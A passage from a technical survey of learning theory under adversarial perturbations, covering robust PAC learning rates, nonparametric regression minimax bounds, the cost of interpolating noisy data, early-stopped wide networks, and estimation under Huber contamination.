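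When the classes are farther apart, the ratio can be very large. With |μ|/σ = 10, the same attack multiplies the exponential factor by about 13,000. But the factor is negligible both before and after the attack, rising only from about 2 × 10⁻²² to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The lower bound holds because the fixed shifts behind the Gaussian floor leave the learner with an ordinary classification problem whose classes are closer together. Any classifier's excess risk under attack is at least its ordinary excess risk on that problem. The upper bound shows that the attacked problem is hardly any harder than the ordinary one. An attack of size r = σ on classes with |μ| = 2σ therefore has about the same effect on the floor and the data needed as doubling the noise.

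These bounds rely on accurate estimates of the mean and covariance, so they apply when the number of examples is much larger than d. The √d gap arises with far fewer than d examples, where such estimates are poor.

### Learning from a class of classifiers

Both Gaussian results assume a particular family of distributions. The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning assumes only that the training pairs and the new input are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, but it compares the learner with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The benchmark is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier in the class. It is never below the floor, and it cannot fall as the perturbation sets grow, because every alteration that fooled a classifier before is still allowed.

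The usual measure of a class's complexity is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, V. This is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way with two labels. Rules of the form "1 above a threshold, 0 below it" have V = 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label a lower point 1 and a higher point 0. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have V = d + 1.

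Without an adversary, the best guaranteed excess risk is of order V/n if some classifier in the class has zero risk, and of order √(V/n) in general. The learner can come close to both rates by choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. The natural robust version, robust empirical risk minimization, chooses the classifier with the fewest training examples on which an adversary could cause an error. Adversarial training approximates this.

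### Why choosing from the class can fail

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that any method that must pick a member of the class, including robust empirical risk minimization, can fail even when the VC dimension V is 1.

Their construction uses 3m points, far enough apart that no altered input could have come from two of them. Each classifier in the class returns −1 at one altered input near each of m of these points, and 1 everywhere else. The class contains one classifier for every choice of m points, and no two classifiers return −1 at the same input. No two inputs can therefore receive all four combinations of labels, so V is at most 1.

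Now let the inputs be evenly spread over 2m of the points, all with label 1. The classifier whose weak spots lie near the other m points is never wrong under attack. A learner that has seen m examples knows at most m of the 2m points where inputs occur. It can choose a classifier without weak spots near those, but it cannot tell at which of the remaining points inputs also occur. On average, at least half of the chosen classifier's weak spots lie near points where inputs occur, so it errs on at least a quarter of new inputs under attack. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every m into a single class with V = 1 for which no amount of data is enough.

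The classifier that returns 1 everywhere would make no errors here, but it is not in the class. A majority vote among three different classifiers from the class also returns 1 everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any input. A learner is called proper if it must return a classifier from the class, and improper otherwise.

### From an exponential bound to a linear one

In the same paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner succeeds whenever V is finite, for any perturbation sets. Their method applies robust empirical risk minimization to small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which adds classifiers one at a time and concentrates on inputs that the earlier ones got wrong. It stops when the classifiers' majority vote is correct on every allowed alteration of every training example.

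Their bound on the excess risk contains the dual VC dimension V*, which is the VC dimension after points and classifiers swap roles. V* is of the same order as V for linear classifiers, but it can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1 in general. For V = 10 that is 2,047, so the bound may require about 2,000 times as much data as ordinary learning, even ignoring its logarithmic factors.

Two papers removed this factor in 2026. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) replaced boosting with bagging, which trains each classifier on a separate random resample of the data and takes a majority vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) reached the same rate with a different kind of resampling and a different proof, and also removed the remaining logarithms from the general case. In the table, "zero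 benchmark" means that some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk.

| Result | Excess risk, zero benchmark | Excess risk, any benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montasser and colleagues | V·V*·log n / n | √(V·V*/n), times logarithms |
| Montasser | V/n | log n · √(V/n) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | V/n | √(V/n) |

All three results hold for two labels, any distribution and any perturbation sets, provided the learner knows the sets. They also assume that the learner can perform robust empirical risk minimization exactly, which nobody can do for large neural networks. If the bound must hold with probability 1 − p, V becomes V + log(1/p) in the last two results. No better bound can hold for all perturbation sets, because the ordinary lower bounds apply when the adversary can change nothing.

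Robust learning can take more computing time than ordinary learning. Montasser's method trains about V* classifiers, whereas ordinary learning needs only three and a vote. He proved that, for some classes, a learner that can use the class only through robust empirical risk minimization must call it at least V* times, however much data it has.

### Why the size of the set drops out

Hanneke and Shaeiri's short proof for a zero benchmark shows why the size of the perturbation sets does not matter. Their learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2, runs robust empirical risk minimization on the kept examples, and takes the majority vote over all possible subsets.

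To measure the error, we leave out each of n + 1 examples in turn and test the vote of the others on it. If an adversary can cause an error on q of the left-out examples, we fix one altered input that does so for each of the q.

1. At the fixed alteration of example i, at least half of the subsets without example i lead to a wrong answer. Those are at least a quarter of all subsets. Counting over the q examples then shows that at least one subset in 16 leads to errors at q/5 or more of the fixed alterations.
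2. A subset that contains example i always leads to the right answer at its alteration, because robust empirical risk minimization makes no error on the examples it uses. A subset that leads to errors at q/5 particular alterations must therefore omit all of those examples, and only a share of 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do.
3. At q fixed inputs, a class of VC dimension V can produce at most about (eq/V)^V patterns of errors, far fewer than 2^q. The subsets from step 1 must all share these few patterns.

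If q were large, the share in step 2 times the number of patterns in step 3 would be less than the 1/16 from step 1. Working this out gives q ≤ 60V.

The perturbation sets enter the argument only through the choice of one altered input per example. Once these inputs are fixed, the class behaves as it would on any q inputs, whether the adversary had two options or infinitely many. In contrast, a proof for a single classifier from robust empirical risk minimization has to cover all the alterations at once.

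Each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the average adversarial risk of the vote is at most 60V/(n + 1). For V = 10, 60,000 examples guarantee an average risk of at most 1%. For linear classifiers of images with 3,072 inputs, the same guarantee requires about 18 million examples. The constant 60 comes from a simple proof, so the true requirement may be much lower. Both papers are recent preprints, but their two different proofs agree on the V/n rate, which is good evidence for it.

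### Why both kinds of result can be true

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase the amount of data needed in the distribution-free setting, whereas Schmidt and colleagues prove an increase of order √d. The √d increase appears when an adversary is added to one easy distribution. The PAC bounds instead compare the hardest distribution with an adversary to the hardest one without, and for linear classifiers the hardest distribution requires a number of examples proportional to d even without an adversary. In the Gaussian problem, robust learning needs more than one example but far fewer than d. The Hölder rates are also worst-case, so they don't rule out an adversary slowing down learning for an individual function.

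Even in the PAC setting, a larger perturbation set can raise the amount of data needed by raising the benchmark. If the benchmark is B, Hanneke and Shaeiri's full bound on the excess risk is a constant times

√(B·V/n) + V/n.

With V = 100 and the constant set to 1, reaching an excess risk of 1% takes 10,000 examples if B = 0 and about 270,000 if B = 0.25. The same bound applies to an ordinary problem with noisy labels and the same benchmark. As with the Gaussian classes, the adversary affects the learner roughly as additional noise would.

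A larger set can also make learning easier. In an example from Montasser and colleagues, the class contains every possible classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so V is infinite and ordinary learning is impossible. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be right under attack, and if one of them has zero risk, a single example is enough to identify it. The benchmark rises to the probability of the rarer label, but the learner only has to choose between two classifiers. The best rate for a particular class and perturbation set can therefore be much better than V/n. Hanneke and Shaeiri list an exact description of that rate as an open problem.

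### When the adversary has k options

Before 2026, most bounds better than the exponential one applied only to restricted perturbation sets. One restriction is that the adversary can turn each input into at most k others. For a single classifier chosen by robust empirical risk minimization, the bound on the amount of data needed then grows by a factor of about log k. This is because the errors an adversary can cause on n examples depend only on the classifier's labels at the nk possible altered inputs. A class of VC dimension V can label these inputs in at most (enk/V)^V ways, and the logarithm of that number, which determines the bound, includes the term V·log k.

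*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gave the first bound, with a factor of k·log k. Montasser and colleagues reduced this to about log k with an improper learner, and a later version of the 2018 paper achieved log k with robust empirical risk minimization alone. Proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the logarithm. In the construction with 3m points, each point has a separate weak spot for every classifier that is vulnerable near it, so k grows exponentially with m. A proper learner fails there with m examples, so it needs on the order of log k examples.

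Even log k can be large. Suppose an image has 3,072 inputs, each an 8-bit pixel value that an adversary may move by up to 8 steps either way. Each input can then take 17 values, so k is 17 to the power 3,072 and log k is about 8,700. The bagging results eliminate this factor, but their learner returns a vote instead of one classifier from the class.

### Comparing with a larger perturbation set

Another way to get better bounds is to lower the standard. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) introduced tolerant learning, in which the adversary attacks the learner with one perturbation set, but the benchmark is the best classifier's risk under a larger set. For example, the learner might face shifts of up to r, while the benchmark allows shifts of up to (1 + γ)r.

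The benchmark is then at least as high as the usual one, and sometimes clearly higher. For the two Gaussian classes with |μ| = 2σ and r = σ, the best linear classifier has a risk of 15.9%. With γ = 0.1 the benchmark rises to 18.4%, so the tolerant guarantee allows 2.5 percentage points more error even with unlimited data.

In return, the learner can treat a ball as if it contained a finite number of points. About (1 + 1/γ)^d balls of radius γr are enough to cover a ball of radius r, and the logarithm of that number is d·log(1 + 1/γ). The best earlier bound for tolerant learning, which Montasser attributes to Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, has this form. Apart from further logarithms, it is of order

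V·(log V + d·log(1 + 1/γ))/n

if the benchmark is zero. For linear classifiers of images with 3,072 inputs and γ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is about 7,400. The 2026 bound of V/n needs neither that factor nor any tolerance.

Tolerance may still allow simpler learners. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, the 2025 paper gives almost proper learners that need an amount of data roughly proportional to V. Fully proper learning remains impossible in general even with tolerance, as a class with V = 1 again shows.

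## Which estimators reach the best possible rate, and which cannot?

The piecewise polynomial estimator that achieves the regression rates sets its window width from r and β, which a learner rarely knows. For Hölder functions, a learner can do almost as well without knowing either, but for some rougher classes no estimator can do so without knowing r. Neural networks can also reach the best rate if training stops early enough, but not if it continues until they fit noisy data exactly.

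### Choosing the window without knowing r or β

In their 2025 paper, Peng and Yang choose a window width for each cell with Lepski's method, which Oleg Lepski introduced in the early 1990s. The learner computes estimates for several widths and keeps the largest width whose estimate agrees with those from all smaller widths, up to the noise. If a wide window's estimate differs by more than noise can explain, the window is missing variation in f.

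In this example, 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each estimate is a plain average. The estimates in the last column are invented.

| Window width | Observations | Standard error | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 79 | 0.023 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 314 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1,257 | 0.006 | 0.41 |

The rule allows two estimates to differ by order √(log n) standard errors of the one with the narrower window, which is about three standard errors here. The estimates for widths 0.05 and 0.1 differ by 0.02, within the allowed 0.07. The estimates for widths 0.1 and 0.2 differ by 0.09, which exceeds the limit of 0.03, so the learner keeps 0.1. When the learner uses polynomials instead of averages, the rule checks whether the wider fit leaves a pattern in the residuals inside the narrower window.

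Peng and Yang proved that the resulting estimator reaches the best possible rate in sup-norm. For finite q, their bound on the adversarial L_q risk is

r^(q·min(1, β)) + (log n / n)^(qβ/(2β+d)).

The second term is larger than in the minimax rate by a power of log n. With squared error, β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the factor is √(log n), or about three. The estimator then has the same guarantee as a learner who knew β but had only about 1,100 observations. The floor term has no log factor, so the difference stops mattering once r is large enough for the floor to dominate.

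The rule does not use r. Its threshold is loose enough to hold in every cell at once, so the adversary gains little from choosing among cells, however many it can reach. This looseness probably makes the rule less accurate than it could be when r is small and the adversary can reach only a few cells.

When Peng and Yang wrote the paper, nobody had shown whether the loss is avoidable. Known results for r = 0 suggest different answers depending on how error is measured. Methods such as cross-validation adapt to β without slowing the rate for ordinary average error, but for the error at a single fixed point, every adaptive estimator must be slower by a logarithmic factor. The adversarial L_q risk lies between these cases because it averages over inputs but takes the worst case near each one.

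The estimator still needs some outside information. The learner must know an upper bound on β to choose polynomials of high enough degree. The threshold also contains a constant that must be "sufficiently large", but the theorem gives no value for it. Finally, the midpoint step still requires knowing the perturbation set.

### Spikes make r indispensable

When s is at most d/2, Sobolev classes contain functions with infinitely high spikes, and Hou and colleagues proved that no estimator can then have the best rate for every r at once. Their example is a function that behaves like log log(1/|x − x₀|) near some point x₀, so that it grows without limit as x approaches x₀. The proof supposes that a continuous predictor, built without knowledge of r, satisfies the bound for all r and n, and derives a contradiction:

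1. Letting r shrink to zero shows that the predictor's ordinary squared error must vanish as n grows.
2. Near x₀, f exceeds any height M, so for large n the predictor must exceed M somewhere near x₀ too. Otherwise its ordinary error could not vanish.
3. Now fix r. The adversary can move every input within r/2 of x₀ to a point where the predictor exceeds M. Most of these inputs have much smaller correct answers, so the risk is at least of order M²·r^d.

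We can make M as large as we like, so the risk at this fixed r grows without limit, but the bound requires it to stay of order r^(2·min(1, s)).

The argument's only assumption about the data is that the predictor approaches f. Even a learner who knew f exactly would face the same obstacle, because a single predictor would have to follow the spike when r is small and flatten it when r is large. A learner who knows r can flatten the spike by the right amount, which is the purpose of the frequency filter in the estimator for s up to d/2.

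How much this matters in practice depends on how sharp the spike is. The function log log(1/t) is about 2.6 at a distance of t = 10⁻⁶ and 5.4 at t = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the damage would grow extremely slowly. Classes with s well below d/2 contain much sharper spikes. For example, the class with d = 2 and s = 1/2 allows a spike like t^(−0.4), which is about 250 at t = 10⁻⁶.

If s is above d/2, every function in the class is bounded and continuous, and the obstacle disappears. In this case, Hou and colleagues use a kernel estimator that projects an ordinary fit onto the Sobolev class. The estimator depends on s but not on r.

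They also built an estimator that uses r but not s. It computes kernel ridge fits with a series of penalties, each half as strong as the last, and uses a version of Lepski's rule to keep the strongest penalty whose fit agrees with the fits under all weaker penalties. It then filters out frequencies above 1/r from that fit, and returns zero everywhere if the result is implausibly large or variable. The bound on its risk is the minimax rate times (log n)⁵.

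That factor is about 66,000 at n = 10,000. For s = 1 and d = 2, with all other constants set to 1, the estimation part of the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁵. The power of the logarithm differs between lines of the appendix, so a more careful proof might well reduce the factor. As it stands, the theorem shows that an estimator can adapt to s without changing the power of n in the rate, but it gives no useful guarantee for realistic sample sizes.

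### Wide networks that stop early

The same paper proves that some neural networks reach the best possible rate without any defence against attacks. The result concerns the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the network is so wide that training barely changes each weight, even though the output changes a lot. The output is then almost a linear function of the changes in the weights, and training is nearly the same as kernel regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel's value for two inputs x and x' is the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at x and at x'.

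Hou and colleagues study fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers and ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network starts with an output of zero everywhere and is trained on squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Kernel theory then describes the whole course of training. Any set of outcomes can be split into patterns, each with its own eigenvalue λ in the kernel matrix of the training inputs. After training for a time t, the network has fitted a share

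1 − exp(−tλ/n)

of each pattern. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Patterns that change sharply from one training input to the next have small eigenvalues and take much longer. Noise is spread over all the patterns, so a network that stops early has learned most of a smooth f but little of the noise.

The theorem assumes that f belongs to a Sobolev class with s above d/2. If training stops at time

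t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)),

the adversarial L_2 risk has the minimax rate. The proof combines two facts. The network is already known to have the best ordinary rate at this time, and its function is still smooth enough, in the Sobolev sense, that it changes little within a typical perturbation set.

The stopping time depends on s but not on r, so one network achieves the best rate against adversaries of every strength. Reaching that rate doesn't require adversarial training, though training on attacked inputs could still reduce the constant.

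The main restriction is the network's width. The known bound on the difference between the network and its kernel approximation shrinks only as the width to the power −1/12, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a network about 10¹² times as wide. The true difference may be far smaller. The theorem also describes an idealised network whose kernel stays fixed. Practical networks change their internal features during training, a case Hou and colleagues leave to future work.

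### Networks trained against attacks

Adversarial training itself has weaker guarantees. *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) analyzes adversarially trained networks under l_∞ attacks of radius ρ. It assumes only that the true function is a Hölder function with β at least 1, whereas earlier work assumed that the function is itself a network of the chosen kind. The analysis therefore also has to bound how well a network can approximate the true function.

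Their networks have a cap on the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. The cap limits how steep the network's function can be, and therefore how much an attack can change its output. A low cap makes the network robust but too stiff to follow f, so the best cap rises with n. For squared error, the bound on the excess adversarial risk is, up to logarithms,

n^(−2β/(2d+5β)) + ρ·n^((d+1)/(2d+5β)).

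The first term is much larger than the minimax estimation error n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With β = 1, d = 2 and constants of 1, the minimax rate gives 0.01 at n = 10,000, while the first term of the bound for adversarial training reaches that value only at n = 1 billion. The second term grows with n. At ρ = 0.02, it is 0.43 for 10,000 observations and 2 for a million. This growth comes from the rising cap, which permits steeper functions, and does not show that trained networks get worse with more data.

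For losses that change at most in proportion to the error, such as absolute error, the attack term shrinks with n. The bound on the excess is n^(−β/(2d+3β)) plus ρ times n^(−(d+3β−1)/(2d+3β)). In the same example at n = 10,000, the first term is 0.27 and the factor multiplying ρ is 0.005, so the attack hardly affects the bound.

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no minimax lower bound was known for general nonparametric problems with an adversary. They noted that the ordinary rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is a valid but trivial lower bound, and conjectured that the true limit depends on the size of the attack. The minimax rates Peng and Yang published in 2025 confirm the conjecture for the total risk, measured against f(x). These rates don't transfer directly to the bounds above, which subtract the best achievable risk and assume the adversary sees the outcome Y.

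A lower bound that holds for all estimators cannot show whether a particular method is optimal. The gap for adversarial training may reflect a limitation of the method or only of the proof, and Peng and Yang explicitly leave the question aside. The upper bounds also assume that training finds the network with the lowest possible worst-case loss, which nobody can verify in practice.

### If training continues

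A network trained indefinitely in the NTK regime fits every training outcome exactly, including the noise. Hou and colleagues proved that if the noise is normal and n·r^d (roughly the number of training inputs within the adversary's reach) tends to infinity, the network's adversarial risk is at least of order log(n·r^d), so it grows without limit. This holds for every bounded f in the class.

The reason is mainly that the fitted function matches noisy training data exactly, rather than anything specific to networks. Suppose k training inputs lie within distance r of x. At each of them, the fitted function equals the true value plus that observation's noise. The largest and smallest of k normal noise values differ by about 2σ√(2·log k), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The outputs the adversary can reach therefore span nearly that range, up to a constant that accounts for the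 variation in f. Only one answer is correct at x, so the adversary can force an error of at least half the spread.

The damage begins before the network fits the data perfectly, since the theorem covers all training times beyond n^(1+6/d). By then the network has fitted even the slowest pattern, whose eigenvalue is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and s = 3/2, the best stopping time is about 250, while the theorem on divergence starts at 10¹⁶, and neither theorem covers the times in between. The 10¹⁶ threshold is conservative, since the closest pair is typically about 1/n apart in two dimensions and the slowest pattern should take a time of about n², or 10⁸, to fit.

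Experiments by Hou and colleagues fill part of this gap. They followed the exact kernel dynamics on a sine curve with one input, a similar function of five inputs, and a medical dataset with ten inputs, for attacks of size 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the risk fell and later rose. The rise was steep with one input, but with more inputs the risk levelled off.

The paper presents all of these curves as support for its lower bound, but only the case with one input variable supports it. With 400 observations and r = 0.05, n·r^d is 20 for one variable and about 0.0001 for five. With five variables, an adversary can almost never reach a training point, so the bound is uninformative. Some of the rise must be ordinary overfitting, because the curves also rise at r = 0.

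They also tried a repair that is applied after training. It adds random noise to each new input many times, discards the most extreme outputs and averages the rest. The repair kept the risk stable on the sine curve even after very long training, but performed poorly on the other two datasets.

### The price of fitting noise

Long training is only one way to fit data exactly, and other methods might do it more safely. In their 2026 paper on interpolation, Peng and Yang therefore ask what the best interpolating estimator can achieve. They say an estimator interpolates with tolerance τ if its predictions come within τ of every training outcome.

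Without an adversary, an estimator can interpolate the training data and still reach the best possible rate. Changing any optimal estimator's values at the n training inputs to the observed outcomes leaves its average error unchanged.

An adversary, however, can move new inputs onto the training inputs. If f = 0 everywhere, the outcome at training input X_i is pure noise ξ_i, and an interpolating estimator must return at least |ξ_i| − τ in absolute value there. The adversary picks the worst training input within reach. Averaging over new inputs gives an extra term, which is added to the usual two in the minimax risk of interpolating estimators:

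average over x of E [ max over X_i within r of x of (|ξ_i| − τ)₊² ],

where the subscript + replaces negative numbers by zero.

The lower bound follows from just the example f = 0 and the ordinary minimax rate. The estimator just described matches this bound by starting from the piecewise polynomial fit and, at each training input, moving the fitted value just far enough to come within τ of the outcome. A smooth function can reach the same rate if each of the resulting spikes is narrow enough, which means a width of order 0.001 for β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000. The extra error therefore comes from the height of the spikes, and making them smooth cannot avoid it.

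### How much tolerance is enough

If τ is at least a certain multiple of √(log n), the extra term is no larger than the ordinary estimation error, so interpolation does not worsen the rate for any r. But a tolerance this large means the learner barely has to fit the noise. For normal noise, β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the constants in the proof give a tolerance of about 5.3σ, and the true function is within that distance of every outcome in all but about one in 700 samples of this size.

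For tolerances that grow more slowly than √(log n), the extra term shrinks more slowly than any power of n once r is of order n^(−1/d) or more. And if τ stays below a fixed multiple of σ, as it does for an exact fit, the extra term has three ranges:

- of order n·r^d while n·r^d is small;
- at least a constant once n·r^d reaches a constant;
- of order log(n·r^d) once n·r^d exceeds a multiple of log n.

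In the first range, the adversary rarely finds a training input within reach. In the second, it usually finds one, and the risk stops converging to zero. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, this happens near r = 0.01. In the third, the adversary can choose among so many training inputs that the risk keeps growing, and the estimator does worse than always predicting zero, which has bounded error because f is bounded.

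Interpolation starts to affect the rate at even smaller perturbations. For β = 1 and d = 2, the term n·r^d exceeds the estimation error once r is larger than n^(−3/4), which is 0.001 for 10,000 observations. Without the interpolation requirement, the critical perturbation size is 0.1, a hundred times as large.

### Why more data can hurt

With more observations, the adversary can choose from more training inputs and find a larger noise value. The next table gives the average squared error that an adversary can force on any exact interpolating estimator when f = 0. Inputs are uniform on the unit square, the noise is normal, the attack is Euclidean, and the edges are ignored.

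| r | Training inputs within reach, n = 10,000 | Forced error, n = 10,000 | Forced error, n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03σ² | 2.0σ² |
| 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.27σ² | 5.5σ² |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 2.0σ² | 9.8σ² |
| 0.05 | 79 | 7.3σ² | 15.8σ² |

In every row, the error grows when there is a hundred times as much data. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A moderate tolerance only delays this growth. With τ = 2σ and r = 0.05, the forced error is 0.6σ² at 10,000 observations and 3.9σ² at a million.

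Adding input variables has the opposite effect, because it spreads the same number of observations more thinly. The risk stops converging near r = n^(−1/d), which for 10,000 observations is 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.4 in ten.

### Interpolation in experiments

Peng and Yang compared six estimators on simulated data with one input between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions for f(x) = x³ − x and 80 observations.

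| Estimator | How closely it fits the data | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local polynomial | no requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, moved at the training inputs | within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, moved at the training inputs | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exactly | 0.534 | 0.959 |
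| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three estimators differ only at the 80 training inputs, so they have the same error without an attack. At r = 0.05, an adversary can reach about two of those inputs from a typical point, which is enough to make the third estimator's error three times the first's. The true function f would also have an error of about 0.055 at this r, so part of every figure in the last column is due to f, not the estimator.

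The singular kernel gives unlimited weight to a training input as x approaches it, which forces the estimator to fit the training data exactly. In theory this estimator has the best ordinary rate, and in the simulation its error is close to that of the plain local polynomial when there is no attack. Under attack its error is five times as large. The figures for the network are much less certain, with standard errors of 0.822 and 2.155.

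The singular kernel also showed the curse of sample size, where error grows with more data. For f(x) = x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 observations raised its error from 1.233 to 2.246, while the local polynomial's error fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

The experiment on real data used the Auto MPG dataset, which records the fuel consumption of 392 cars. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 of the cars for up to 1,000 passes through the data, and repeated this for 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median error on unaltered test inputs rose slightly, from 0.595 after 30 passes to 0.681 after 1,000. When the adversary could change each input by a tenth of its range, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042 over the same period. With all the predictors, both errors were lower and the attack did relatively less additional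 harm late in training, which is consistent with the argument about dimension.

The error under attack was lowest after about 20 passes and the ordinary error after about 30. A learner who stops training when the error on clean validation data is lowest may stop too late for robustness. The early-stopping theorem does not rule this out, because it determines the best stopping time only up to a constant. The experiment does not isolate the effect of interpolation, since a network's function can become steeper in many ways during training.

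### Does interpolation explain fragile deep networks?

Peng and Yang conclude that interpolation may be a key reason deep networks are so easy to attack, and that a network that nearly interpolates its training data cannot be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. The second claim follows from their theorems, but only under conditions that many networks may not meet.

One condition is that the outcomes are noisy. If σ = 0, the extra term vanishes and the theorem gives no reason to avoid an exact fit. An exact fit may still cause harm through other mechanisms. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 result that interpolating estimators in high-dimensional linear regression can be vulnerable even without noise.

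The network must also fit every observation closely. To guarantee this, the corollary for deep networks requires the average squared training error to be at most a constant times σ²/n, so the total over all n observations must stay bounded as n grows. Ordinary training may not reach an error this small. With 10,000 observations, an average squared error of 1% of the noise variance would be a very close fit, but the total would be 100σ².

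This condition is probably stricter than necessary. Suppose that f = 0 and the average squared training error is 0.01σ². About 32% of the noise values exceed σ in absolute value. If the network's output at one of those inputs is below σ/2 in absolute value, its squared training error there is at least σ²/4, which can happen at no more than 4% of all inputs. At the remaining 28% or more, the output is at least σ/2 in absolute value, although the correct value is zero. Once the adversary can reach a few training inputs from a typical point, the adversarial risk is therefore again at least a constant times σ². The logarithmic growth may disappear, because the training errors could be concentrated at the inputs with the largest noise values.

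For images, the most important assumption is that the adversary can reach a training input. In CIFAR-10, the usual attack is far too small to move any test image onto a training image with another label, so the extra term is zero, even if some training labels are wrong. Yet the same attack easily fools standard image classifiers. Something else must make them fragile, perhaps errors that extend far beyond the training images, which a lower bound based only on the fitted points does not account for. The theory applies most directly to problems like the car data, with few input variables, noisy outcomes and many observations within the adversary's reach.

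## What is the floor when the training data are altered?

In poisoning, the adversary alters the training data instead of the new inputs. A learner who knew the true function would then make no error, so the floor is defined here as the error that remains when the learner has unlimited altered data. Some error remains because two different true functions can lead to the same altered data.

### The modulus of continuity

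Suppose the learner wants to estimate a number θ, such as a mean. If the adversary can make data from θ₁ and data from θ₂ look exactly alike, no amount of data will tell the learner which one is true. Whatever the learner answers, the error is at least half the distance between θ₁ and θ₂ in one of the two cases. The modulus of continuity is the largest such distance:

modulus = sup of |θ₁ − θ₂| over all pairs of truths that the adversary can make identical.

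*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), a review, traces the idea to work by Donoho and Liu.

When θ is a single number, the floor is exactly half the modulus. With unlimited data, the learner knows the altered distribution, can work out every θ that could have produced it, and can return the midpoint between the smallest and the largest. The half-spread formula follows from the same reasoning, applied to possible inputs instead of possible values of θ. When θ is a vector and error is Euclidean distance, the floor can be higher than half the modulus, because three possible values of θ may form an equilateral triangle, and no point is within half a side of all three corners. By Jung's theorem, the floor for vectors lies between 0.5 and 0.71 times the modulus.

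### A fraction of arbitrary outliers

In the model that Huber introduced in 1964, each observation comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution Q that the adversary chooses freely:

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

To make two true distributions P₁ and P₂ indistinguishable, the adversary must add to each the probability it lacks compared with the other. The required probability mass is (1 − ε) times their total variation distance, and the adversary can add only ε. The two can therefore be made indistinguishable exactly when this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε).

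For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a distance D apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(D/2) − 1. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.111, which gives D = 0.28. The floor for estimating the mean is half of D, or 0.14.

The median reaches this floor. The adversary shifts it the most by putting all the outliers on one side. With unlimited data, the median then lies at the point m where (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, which is again 0.14 for ε = 0.1. This equation is the same as the one for the floor, so the median is optimal for every ε below 1/2. By contrast, 10% of outliers at a value of 1,000 would shift the sample mean by 100.

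| Altered fraction ε | Floor for a normal mean | Observations at which 1/√n equals the floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 6,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1 |

For small ε the floor is about 1.25ε. It becomes infinite at ε = 1/2, where the outliers can look like a full set of observations with any other mean. The mean of n clean observations has a typical error of 1/√n, so the last column shows how soon the outliers become the main source of error.

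### Ordinary rate or modulus, whichever is larger

With limited data, the floor again combines with the estimation error. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that in Huber's model the minimax risk is at least of order

ordinary minimax rate or modulus, whichever is larger.

This lower bound holds for any family of distributions and any loss function, with the modulus measured by that loss. Up to constants, it has the same form as the earlier rates for attacks on new inputs. It shows that a large error occurs with at least some fixed probability. The bound is not stated for the average error because there is always a tiny chance that the adversary controls every observation, and if the mean can be any number, this alone makes the average error infinite.

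*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves a matching upper bound under two conditions. The loss must be equivalent to squared total variation distance, and a finite number of distributions must be able to approximate the whole family to any given accuracy. The paper's estimator compares the candidate distributions in pairs. For each pair, it takes the set of values that are more likely under one candidate than under the other, and checks which candidate better predicts the share of observations in that set. It returns the candidate that wins the most comparisons. Outliers, however extreme, can change each of these shares by only about ε.

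This procedure does not use ε, which is an advantage because nobody can estimate ε from the data. A sample in which the adversary altered 5% of the observations could also have come from an adversary who altered 10% and made half of those look normal.

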